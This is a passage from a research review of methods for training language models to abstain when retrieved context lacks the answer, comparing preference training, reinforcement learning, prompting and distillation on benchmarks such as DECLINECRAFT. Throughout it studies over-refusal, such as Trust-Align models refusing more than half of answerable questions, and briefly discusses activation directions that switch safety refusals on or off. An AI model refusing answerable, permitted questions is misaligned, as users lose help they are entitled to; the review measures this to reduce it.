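The models' false-refusal rates after training depended more on the test than on the models' starting point. The average rate was 27% on ASQA, 41% on QAMPARI and 60% on ELI5. It was higher on tests with a smaller share of answerable questions, which was 64% for ASQA, 30% for QAMPARI and 21% for ELI5. Tests with a smaller share may simply have harder material, in which the documents support the answer only in part or in different words. A developer who tested these models only on ASQA would have badly underestimated their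 over-refusal on ELI5.

Separation also improved, so these changes weren't only shifts in the threshold. In the 23 of 27 cases where separation can be calculated before and after training, it rose on average from about 0.5 to about 0.95. It increased in 20 of them, and the three exceptions are all Qwen-2.5-7b, which had the highest separation on each test before training. Trust-Align seems to have helped most where a model was bad at following the instruction to refuse. However, the preference pairs may account for little of the improvement, since SFT on the chosen responses gave nearly the same separation on ASQA.

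### Images and missing tools

The starting point also seems to matter in two other studies, but neither reports a false-refusal rate. The closest available measure is how well the model did on tasks it could do.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They chose clear images with questions that require encyclopedic knowledge, so the model can see what is shown but may not know the answer. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly in at least seven of ten attempts. They used 20,000 training examples and 3,000 test questions, of which about 60% were known.

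In the preference pairs, a right answer was preferred to a refusal for known questions, and a refusal was preferred to the model's most confident wrong answer for unknown ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came before preference training. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, first with a plain prompt and then with a prompt that allowed refusals and gave two examples. It reports right answers as a share of all questions.

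| Training | Right answers, plain prompt | Correct-refusal rate, plain prompt | Right answers, refusal prompt | Correct-refusal rate, refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 4.5% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 81.8% | 27.6% | 92.0% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 13.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 34.8% | 42.8% | 61.3% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 35.3% | 40.0% | 66.3% |

The untrained model answered almost everything. SFT taught it to refuse, but it then gave many fewer right answers. DPO restored those answers and removed most of the new refusals. One likely reason is that only about 40% of the data favored a refusal, an imbalance that by itself pushes DPO toward answering. In one example, the SFT model refused to name a location in Norway that the untrained model had identified. In another, both the untrained model and the DPO model wrongly answered "Thomas Telford" to a question beyond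 their knowledge, while the CPO and ORPO models refused.

The results for ORPO and SFT differed much more here than in Suresh and colleagues' tests on unanswerable image questions. This may be because the preference pairs here include some refusals as the rejected response, which the data in those tests probably lacked.

Song, Hu and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of right answers and correct refusals. They describe ORPO's 60.0% as the leading score for the smaller model with the plain prompt, but their table lists SFT at 67.1%. SFT also leads for the 13-billion-parameter model with that prompt, at 73.5% compared with ORPO's 66.2%. With the refusal prompt, preference training scores highest, with CPO at 67.3% for the smaller model and ORPO at 76.6% for the larger one, which scores 69.4% without training. As with Cheng and colleagues' totals, the ranking depends on how many of the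 test questions are unknown.

An analysis of the ORPO model comes closer to measuring discrimination. Song, Hu and colleagues made the model produce "I don't know" for every question and recorded the average log-probability per token:

| Questions | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 | +0.17 |

The developers regard the larger increase in refusal probability for unknown questions as proof that the model has learned the limits of its knowledge. But refusal also became more likely for known questions, by about 70% as much, and the gap between the two kinds of question grew only from 0.08 to 0.13. By this measure, the model mostly became more likely to refuse in general, with a smaller improvement in telling the two kinds apart. The averages also don't show how much the values varied from question to question,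 so the gap alone can't show how well they separate known from unknown questions.

*The Reasoning Trap* concerns missing software tools. Its test has 296 tools, each with requests that only that tool can fulfill, such as asking for the current time in Park Forest Village. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model fails if it invents a tool or uses the irrelevant one.

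The researchers applied DPO to ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that reinforcement learning had made much better at using tools and much worse at noticing when they were missing. They measured usefulness separately, as the average reward on tasks where the model had the right tools:

| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward with the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
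| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Instructing the model not to use tools that weren't provided made almost no difference. DPO reversed about 60% of the increase in failures that followed reinforcement learning, but it also removed about half of the gain in usefulness.

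The lower reward could mean that a model that had always acted began to refuse tasks it could do. But the pairs also penalized needless refusals, which should have discouraged this. The model may instead have become worse at calling tools, for example by choosing the wrong arguments. Counting its refusals on tasks where it had the right tools would show how much of the drop in reward came from over-refusal.

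## Performance on new questions, harder contexts and other instructions

The developers' own tests resemble their training data. DTA's training and test questions come from the same three datasets, and Trust-Align also draws both from a single set of three datasets. Random passages appeared in both the training and test data for the Australian model. A model can do well on such tests by relying on patterns that don't hold in other data.

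*DECLINECRAFT*, which Thakur and colleagues published in October 2026, is a test that neither Trust-Align nor DTA was designed for. It includes results for two Trust-Align models.

### Questions about later versions of *Minecraft*

*Minecraft* keeps gaining new items and creatures, and its wiki records when each page first appeared. Thakur and colleagues made two collections of pages from the wiki. The first contains the 2,642 pages that existed on 31 March 2025, split into 11,612 passages, and is the only one models can search. The second contains 170 pages created after that date.

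A language model wrote the questions in four steps:

1. It read three random passages from the older collection and wrote a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains.
2. A search found passages similar to the scenario, in the older collection for an answerable question and in the newer one for an unanswerable question. A program picked one of the top five at random.
3. The model listed facts that this passage contained and a few comparison passages didn't. The program picked one.
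4. The model wrote a question with that fact as its answer and added it to the scenario.

A second model then checked every question against the older collection. It kept answerable questions only if the passages it found contained the answer, and unanswerable questions only if they didn't. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

Both kinds of question come from the same process, so a question's wording reveals little about which kind it is. Thakur and colleagues also excluded questions with words like "new" or "recently". A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.57 with the names of game items removed and 0.80 with them included, where 0.5 is chance. A model could therefore partly tell the two kinds apart by treating an unfamiliar name as a warning sign, though doing so is fairly sensible.

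A model can guess the answers to some of the unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS 120B, whose knowledge ends in June 2024, scored 19.8% on them without any passages, probably by answering as if new items worked like old ones. The benchmark counts these correct guesses as failures to abstain. No model with an unpublished knowledge cut-off scored higher, so there is no sign that any of them was trained on the newer pages.

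On the unanswerable questions, only an abstention that neither denies the premise nor includes a guess counts as correct. On the answerable questions, an abstention scores 0 and any other response counts as an attempt. Three judge models score each attempt as 1, 0.5 or 0.

### Trust-Align on the *Minecraft* questions

Thakur and colleagues compared the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Trust-Align models with the Qwen2.5 models from which Song and colleagues had trained them. Each model received five passages per question.

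The base models' attempt rates follow from their accuracy scores. Since an abstention scores 0, accuracy over all answerable questions is the attempt rate times the accuracy of the attempts. For the smaller base model that gives 49.1/50.3, or 97.6%. (The same calculation reproduces the published attempt rates of both Trust-Align models to within 0.1 points.)

| Model | Correct-refusal rate | Answerable questions attempted | False-refusal rate | Separation | Answer accuracy |
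|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 1.61 | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 56.4% | 1.08 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | 95.7% | 4.3% | 1.89 | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.3% | 1.08 | 24.5% |

Both Trust-Align models refuse nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions, but they also refuse more than half of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models "along the trade-off rather than beyond it".

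Judging by the separation figures, the trained models did worse than the base models would have done with only a lower threshold for refusing. If the 3B base model had lowered its threshold until it refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, it would have refused about 36% of the answerable ones, compared with 56% after training. For the 7B model, the corresponding figure is about 27%, compared with 57% after training. Both drops in separation are well beyond sampling error.

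However, the threshold moved so far here that the formula's assumption of equal spreads matters. If the bell curve for unanswerable questions were wider than the curve for answerable questions by a third for the 3B model and by three quarters for the 7B model, a shift in the threshold alone would produce exactly these rates. An improvement in discrimination would require an even wider curve, so discrimination most likely stayed the same or got worse.

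Thakur and colleagues base their verdict on a different comparison. For any attempt rate, they take the highest correct-refusal rate among the other models that attempt at least that share of answerable questions. All 40 other configurations, each a model with step-by-step reasoning on or off, attempted at least 78.7% of these questions, so none had an attempt rate close to Trust-Align's, which was about 43%.

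The nearest configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, attempted 78.7% of answerable questions and correctly refused 87.7% of unanswerable ones. If it also refused 45% of its remaining attempts at random, it would attempt about as many answerable questions as Trust-Align and correctly refuse 93%. Gemini is a more capable model, so this comparison is weak evidence about the training. Adding random refusals to the two base models in the same way would give only 71% and 81% correct refusals, so Trust-Align's extra refusals were better than random ones.

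They weren't much better at picking out hard questions, though. Trust-Align 3B refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its base model scored 43.2% on those 395 and 49.1% on all 700, while the other configurations scored 65.7% and 68.5%, respectively.

Thakur and colleagues also found that the Trust-Align models were about as accurate as their base models on the questions each model attempted. But the base models attempted nearly everything, including the questions that Trust-Align refused. On just the questions that Trust-Align attempted, the published averages imply that the 3B base model scored 56.7%, against Trust-Align's 52.2%. For the 7B models, the figures are 65.3% and 57.4%. The training seems to have made the models somewhat less accurate, as well as leading them to attempt many fewer questions.

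### How much the different standard explains

Thakur and colleagues caution that Trust-Align was trained to answer only from the documents, whereas *DECLINECRAFT* also accepts answers from memory. The results therefore measure how well the training carries over to a different task, not how well it works on the task Song and colleagues designed it for.

But the difference in standards can't explain most of the refusals. For 91.0% of the answerable questions, the search returned the passage the question came from. Even if Trust-Align had refused all of the other 9%, it would still have refused 52–53% of the questions whose source passage it was given. This is close to the 57% false-refusal rate of the trained Qwen-2.5-7b on ELI5, where Song and colleagues applied their own standard.

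The prompt may explain some of the rest. The Trust-Align models were tested with the benchmark's prompt, which words the refusal differently from their training prompt and invites the model to use its own knowledge. A run with that training prompt would show how much this mattered. The comparison also has no SFT version of the same models, so it doesn't show whether the preference loss or the training data caused the over-refusal.

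### Passages on the right topic

Trust-Align's training included hard negative contexts, which most abstention data lacks. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* shows most clearly how much harder these contexts are. Besides the three ways of filling contexts described earlier, the researchers tried two more search methods, both with and without the answer passage. Four existing models, none trained by the researchers, answered 100 questions in each condition.

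In the table, every response that didn't attempt an answer counts as a refusal. A few may have been unreadable instead, so the false-refusal rates could be slightly too high.

| How the researchers chose the other passages | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% | 21.5% | 2.43 |
| GloVe (an older method based on word vectors) | 90.0% | 29.8% | 1.81 |
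| Contriever (a neural search by meaning) | 76.8% | 27.2% | 1.34 |
| BM25 (a keyword search) | 74.0% | 25.0% | 1.32 |
| Nomic (a neural search by meaning) | 73.8% | 25.0% | 1.31 |

With random passages, the models answered one in 20 of the questions they should have refused. With passages from a keyword search or a neural search, they answered about one in four, and they also refused slightly more of the questions they could have answered. Separation fell by almost half, so the models were worse at judging these contexts, not just more willing to answer.

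This is a reason to be careful with the separation of 4.63 that Maniyar and colleagues' model reached on random passages, since real search engines return passages like those in the lower rows.

The researchers attribute GloVe's 90% to its passages being obviously unrelated to the question. Yet when the answer passage was present, GloVe's passages interfered the most. Only 54.5% of responses were fully supported, correct and complete, compared with 64.0% when the answer passage was among random ones. A context full of loosely related text may make a model overlook the one useful passage, but the study doesn't test this.

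In *DECLINECRAFT*, several changes meant to improve the search made models abstain less. Across 12 models, the average correct-refusal rate was 59.4% with keyword search and 54.7% with the standard mix of keyword search and search by meaning. It fell to 49.8% when separate models rewrote the query and reordered the results. Few of these differences are significant for any single model, but the last drop occurred in all 12. Across 11 models, raising the number of passages from five to ten lowered the average from 56.8% to 51.7%.

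Letting models search for more passages had a larger effect. A model that judged its context insufficient could request up to two more rounds of search. Across all 40 configurations, the average rate of correct refusals fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

One unanswerable question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature from a later update. With five passages, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained. After further searching, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It then wrote that people sometimes call the Magma Cube a Sulfur Cube and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

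When Thakur and colleagues removed the player scenarios from the start of the questions, correct refusals rose from 50.9% to 57.4% on average across 10 models, with almost no change in attempts on answerable questions. The scenarios pull in passages about familiar parts of the game, such as horses, that don't cover the missing fact.

None of these models were trained specifically to abstain. But a developer who trains a model on passages from one search engine sets its abstention threshold for those passages. Upgrading the search engine could change both error rates even if the model stays the same, so the refusal rates need to be measured again after each upgrade.

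### New subjects

The legal researchers also tested whether preference training carries over to a new subject. They trained Ministral-8B on general question-and-context pairs with no legal material. It then favored the better response in 67.6% of the length-balanced legal pairs described earlier, up from 59.3%. Gemma 2-2B rose from 61.8% to 66.4%, a change within sampling error.

Their other transfer test involves no refusals. They trained Ministral-8B on the general pairs plus the pairs about criminal law in Victoria, then had it choose between "Yes" and "No" for 500 questions about US housing law, each with the relevant statute. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. On 117 questions from US bar exams, it rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

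The researchers interpret the housing result as the model getting better at telling questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No". Before training, it chose "Yes" nearly every time, so it got 100% of the "Yes" questions and 0.3% of the "No" questions right. After training, it got 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions right, which raised the average of the two rates from 50.2% to 67.4%.

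But the bell-curve calculation used for refusals applies here too. The trained model's rates imply a separation of 0.92, and a model with that separation and an extreme preference for "Yes" would also score 100% and 0.3%. The untrained model may have been just as good at telling the statutes apart, with only its threshold set badly enough to make its answers useless. The change is still an improvement for users, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to read statutes better.

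Sun and colleagues tested DTA beyond general trivia on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They sorted the questions in the same way as before. They report that the change in data type affected performance, but that the model still abstained appropriately and kept its gain in overall accuracy. This wording suggests that they tested the model they had trained on general questions, rather than a new one trained on biomedical data.

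A gain in overall accuracy is weak evidence of transfer because the measure also counts correct refusals. If a model usually answers questions on a subject incorrectly, refusing at random will often replace a wrong answer with a correct refusal. This can raise its score even if the model is no better at identifying which questions to refuse.

Sun and colleagues also used ConFiQA, a dataset that includes counterfactual passages, which are passages with altered facts. They treat the altered passages as noise and the original ones as containing the answer. Bi and colleagues, who built ConFiQA for *Context-DPO*, did nearly the opposite and preferred responses that follow the altered passage.

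Suppose a passage says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Under DTA's labels, a model that has the correct knowledge should answer "Paris", and one that doesn't should abstain. Under the labels in *Context-DPO*, both should answer "Rome". The passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, even though it is false. A model without the correct knowledge cannot tell that the passage is wrong, so under DTA's labels it must abstain even though the context looks adequate. Low scores on such questions would reflect the labels more than the model's ability to recognize missing information.

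### What happens when the instruction changes

A model may learn to abstain only when its prompt tells it to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and Xiaomi, found an extreme case of this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer.

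In one experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from all test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They conclude that the ability to refuse depends on the instruction and advise developers to keep one in the system prompt, the fixed text that comes before a user's request.

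A result of exactly zero is surprising, since half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. One possible reason is that, in reinforcement learning, the model earns the 0.1 points for refusing only if it refuses during training. If it never does so without the instruction, there is nothing to reinforce. A preference pair includes the refusal, so training can make it more likely even if the model would never have written it. Alternatively, the model may have objected in some other way, as Llama 3.2 1B did when Maniyar and colleagues removed its template, and the scoring missed it.

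Trained refusals can persist without an instruction to refuse. In the image study by Suresh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 88.7% of unanswerable questions after DPO with no such instruction. *DECLINECRAFT* doesn't show whether the same is true of Trust-Align, because its standard prompt also tells the model to refuse when it lacks the answer.

Suresh and colleagues studied instructions in more detail with untrained models. They gave three models the same unanswerable image questions with one of three instructions, placed before or after the question. The first asked the model to refuse if the image didn't provide enough evidence. The second asked it to refuse if the request "should not be answered", without giving a reason. The third, a deliberate mismatch, asked it to withhold details only for harmful requests and to answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless.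 The refusal rates were:

| Instruction | Position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Not enough evidence | Before | 40.9% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Not enough evidence | After | 33.3% | 57.4% | 79.9% |
| No reason given | Before | 55.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| No reason given | After | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful requests only | Before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
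| Harmful requests only | After | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.4% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt can be as effective as preference training. InternVL3-8B refused 65.5% of the questions when the evidence instruction preceded them, compared with 31.1% after DPO without any instruction. The two methods were equally effective for the smallest model.

The best position for an instruction depends on the model. Both InternVL3 models refused more when the first two instructions came before the question, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more when they came after it.

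Many individual decisions also changed in ways the totals don't show. When Suresh and colleagues moved an instruction from one position to the other, between 13.7% and 23.6% of the questions switched between an answer and a refusal. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total with the safety instruction changed by less than one point, yet 14.8% of its decisions flipped. A model that based its decisions on the image wouldn't switch so often. Some of the refusals in any test like this probably depend on incidental details of the prompt.

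In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur and colleagues replaced the benchmark's usual prompt with one from *RefusalBench* that tells the model to answer only from the context, and they supplied a single passage. Nine configurations refused 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, they had refused 5–19% of the answerable questions.

Much of that increase came from compliance with the instruction. The passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of the answerable cases, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would have refused about half of them. Changing this instruction changes which refusals are correct, so a developer who does so has to relabel the test to match.

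In the second, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used the prompt template of Abstain-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning that showed the same trade-off as the others. The template alone raised the untrained model's correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowered its attempts on answerable questions to 75.9%. The resulting separation of 1.40 is lower than the 1.61 with the usual prompt but higher than Trust-Align 3B's 1.08. For this benchmark, changing the prompt would have been cheaper and better than Trust-Align's training, unless a developer was willing to give up another third of the answerable questions to gain 14 more points of correct refusals.

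### Refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety

Several findings about preference training and refusal wording come from studies of safety refusals. How far they apply to abstaining when the context is insufficient depends partly on whether a model produces both kinds of refusal in the same way. Recognizing a harmful request is a different task from noticing that a passage lacks a date, but the two kinds of refusal could share a later step, such as a threshold for declining or a set of opening phrases.

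The safety instruction in Suresh and colleagues' experiment told the models to answer harmless questions normally, but InternVL3-2B's refusal rate on harmless questions still nearly doubled, from 13.9% to 27.1%. Mentioning refusal of harmful requests apparently made this model, the smallest, more likely to refuse in general. The effect was much weaker in InternVL3-8B and absent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The word "refuse" in the prompt may also have had this effect regardless of the reason given for refusing.

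More direct evidence would have to come from inside the models. Earlier research found directions in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that turn safety refusals on or off. Suresh and colleagues looked for a similar direction for missing evidence:

1. They collected unanswerable questions that a model had refused without being told to, and others of the same types that it had answered.
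2. At one layer of the model, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each group. The difference between the two averages is the direction.
3. While the model processed new questions, they added a fixed amount of this direction to its activations.

This raised refusals under different prompt instructions, though by less than training did. The researchers saw no sign that the model began refusing simple requests to describe an image, and no detectable loss on a general test of reasoning about images. They compared the direction with a random one and with one from shuffled labels.

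Neither comparison shows whether the direction for missing evidence is the same as the one for safety. Testing this would require adding the safety direction and counting refusals of harmless unanswerable questions, then adding the evidence direction and counting refusals of harmful requests. If each direction affected only its own kind of refusal, the mechanisms would be largely separate.

The answer matters to developers who train one kind of refusal without testing the other. A hypothetical model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones that sound harmful. It also refuses 80% of questions with insufficient context and 20% of those with sufficient context. If a developer raises the threshold by 0.5 to reduce needless safety refusals, the model refuses 87% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

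If the threshold is shared, the other rates also fall, to 63% and 9%. The model then answers over a third of the questions it should refuse for lack of information, and a safety test won't detect this. If the mechanisms are separate, those rates don't change.

The training could also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, because answer pairs make "I can't answer that" less likely for thousands of questions. Refusal pairs have the opposite effect, so a balanced mix may do little harm, but neither kind of pair includes harmful requests that would teach the model to keep refusing them. DTA's models can't be used to test this because, as Sun and colleagues note, they had no safety training. A developer can test a model that has had safety training by measuring all four rates before and after training on the pairs.

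## Reinforcement learning, distillation and decoding as alternatives

Both responses in a preference pair are fixed before training starts. Training on the pair keeps lowering the probability of the same rejected response, even if the model would no longer write it, and can't correct mistakes the model has picked up since. The pair also records which response is better but not by how much. Other methods use the model's current responses, contexts that grow piece by piece, other models' probabilities, or the model's own uncertainty as it writes.

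### Rewards for the model's own responses

Reinforcement learning scores the responses that the model writes during training. Several recent abstention methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring as the KDD Cup. Suppose the model writes four wrong answers and one abstention. The average is −0.8, so the abstention is 0.8 above it and becomes more likely. If the model instead writes three right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.4 and the abstention becomes less likely. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer, and the signal changes as the model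 does. (An application that accepts only documented answers still needs labels, because a correct guess would earn full marks.)

This doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains why training can drift toward refusing. The model earns the reward just by abstaining when the evidence is insufficient, but it has to attempt an answer and get it right when the evidence is sufficient. The paper proposes adding irrelevant passages to sufficient contexts so that the model practices answering despite them. The drift can be large, as with the contest model that refused 90.9% of questions after ordinary reinforcement learning.

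By contrast, *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, GRPO after SFT improved performance on fully answerable requests and largely preserved refusals of the others. Adjusting the reward further may not add much. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the abstention reward according to how the model's other responses to the same question turn out, and this beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

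### A reward for explaining what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to refuse and then explain what it lacks. One of their problems asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y, so a good response says that y is missing. They ran SFT on about 4,600 examples with written-out reasoning, then GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

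| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" and a correct explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" without a correct explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Anything else | 0 |

These numbers set the threshold for refusing. Suppose the model gets 70% of the answerable questions it attempts right and explains 80% of its correct refusals properly, which is about what the final model did. A correct refusal is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 points on average. Refusing scores higher on average than answering if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 66%. With no penalty for a needless refusal, the threshold would be 45%.

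Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions from eight subjects. "Right answers" is the share of answerable questions, and "right explanations" the share of unanswerable ones:

| Version | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Separation | Right answers | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | −0.43 | 48.8% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 0.97 | 50.4% | 44.4% |
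| SFT | 51.9% | 17.3% | 0.99 | 55.4% | 37.0% |
| SFT, also on the reinforcement learning questions | 78.4% | 24.1% | 1.49 | 47.1% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | 65.1% | 12.5% | 1.54 | 53.3% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 1.28 | 46.1% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 1.10 | 57.1% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1, penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.30 | 57.2% | 55.1% |

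Correct refusals rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while false refusals rose by only 1.6 points. But the untrained model is a strange baseline. Its negative separation would mean that it refused answerable questions more readily than unanswerable ones, and the scoring may have missed some of its refusals. Five examples in the prompt were enough to raise its correct refusals to 59.2%.

The penalty mainly controls the refusal threshold. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut false refusals from 36.2% to 20.4% and correct refusals from 82.4% to 68.1%, while the separation between the two stayed practically the same. The results for the middle setting don't fall neatly between the other two, so there is some noise in these figures.

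SFT on the larger dataset separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than Abstain-R1 did, which suggests that reinforcement learning isn't needed to learn the distinction. However, the SFT model's rate of correct answers was 10 points lower. Reinforcement learning without SFT gave the best separation, but the model rarely explained its refusals correctly. SFT therefore seems to have improved the explanations rather than the ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

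Results also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, which supplied all the reinforcement learning problems, false refusals fell from 4.5% to 0.4% and separation reached 3.1. On questions of world knowledge, false refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0% and separation reached only 0.5. In reading comprehension, the subject closest to answering from documents, Abstain-R1 refused 76.0% of the unanswerable questions and 29.0% of the answerable ones.

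*DECLINECRAFT* tests Abstain-R1 on unfamiliar questions, with retrieved passages that the model never had in training. Thakur and colleagues found that Abstain-R1 refused 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. The untrained model, given only Abstain-R1's prompt template, already refused 75.7% and attempted 75.9%, so training added only 12 points of correct refusals and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

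With the template held constant, separation rose from 1.40 to 1.78, more than sampling error would be likely to produce. Thakur and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 only moves along the trade-off, because Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its correct refusals and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemini is a demanding comparison for a three-billion-parameter model. Abstain-R1 did improve on its own base model, though its 1.78 isn't clearly better than the 1.61 the base model reached with the benchmark's usual prompt. It also gave fewer right answers overall, with an accuracy of 44.9% against 49.1%.

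### Adding evidence one piece at a time

Mirrored pairs show a question in two contexts. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, use four. For the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born, their levels would look like this:

1. Passages that don't identify the answer.
2. A passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director.
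3. The same passage and one that gives Bong's year of birth.
4. Both passages and some redundant text.

In Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, the model should abstain at the first two levels and answer at the last two. The method scores each level by subtracting the log-probability of a special abstention token from that of the answer's opening token or tokens. A positive score means the model leans toward answering.

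Training combines SFT at every level with penalties on the scores. One penalty applies if the second level's score isn't far enough below zero or the third level's isn't far enough above zero. If the required distance is 1 and the scores are −0.2 and 0.5, this penalty is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Other terms keep the first two levels' scores below zero, limit how far the score drops at the fourth level, and protect ordinary answerable questions.

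Like the losses without a reference model, these penalties correct an existing bias toward refusing. Unlike the DPO loss, they disappear once the scores are far enough from zero. Using the same token for every refusal avoids most of the problems with wording and length.

Sato and colleagues built 2,400 such chains from three datasets whose questions require several facts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in four ways on the same questions. The refusal-tuning baseline trains the model to label each example "sure" or "unsure" before answering. The token-level baseline trains it to produce a rejection token, and also uses that token's probability during decoding.

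| Measure | Boundary training | Answers only | Refusal tuning | Token-level abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains at the first two levels | 93.4% | 0% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| Leans toward answering at the third level | 83.3% | 100% | 57.0% | 93.0% |
| First leans toward answering at exactly the third level | 80.7% | 0% | 41.2% | 78.1% |
| Refuses ordinary answerable questions | 23.4% | 0% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
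| Gives unsupported answers to other unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 77.8% | 16.3% | 10.1% |

Boundary training clearly beats refusal tuning on the chains, but the token-level baseline is at least as good as boundary training. In the first two rows, the separation is about 2.9 for the token-level baseline, 2.5 for boundary training and 1.5 for refusal tuning. Boundary training is only slightly better at finding the exact level, and its confidence drops more often when redundant text is added.

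The extra structure also did not reduce over-refusal on ordinary questions, where all three abstention methods refused about 24% of them. The experiment used one small model and one training run, so the 2.6-point gap in the third row could easily be chance.

### A strong and a weak teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point. The student therefore gets feedback on each token of its own text, whereas a preference pair compares whole responses.

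*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher that is weaker than the student. At each position, the method compares the probabilities that the three models give to the student's 16 most likely tokens. If the strong teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, and the weak teacher gives it a lower one, training makes the token more likely. If the order is reversed, training makes it less likely. Tokens that fit neither pattern have no effect, nor do tokens for which either teacher's probability is within 5 percentage points of the student's.

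Suppose the next token would begin a refusal, and the strong teacher gives it a probability of 60%, the student 30% and the weak teacher 5%. The student then learns to give it a higher probability. If the weak teacher gave it 40%, the token would have no effect, because both teachers would then give it a higher probability than the student does, which doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

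The experiments used SQuAD 2.0, with instructions to answer from the passage or abstain. The training set included only questions that the weak teacher got wrong in all eight attempts and the strong teacher got right at least once. The loss uses no answerability labels, but this filter uses the correct responses.

The paper doesn't report false refusals. It does report F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference. Under SQuAD's standard scoring, a correct abstention gets full marks, and about half of the 11,873 test questions are unanswerable. That makes it possible to calculate F1 on the answerable half:

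| Student | Training | Correct-refusal rate | F1 on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 55.7% | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Best distillation from the strong teacher alone | 69.9% | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Both teachers | 71.6% | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 46.2% | 75.4 |
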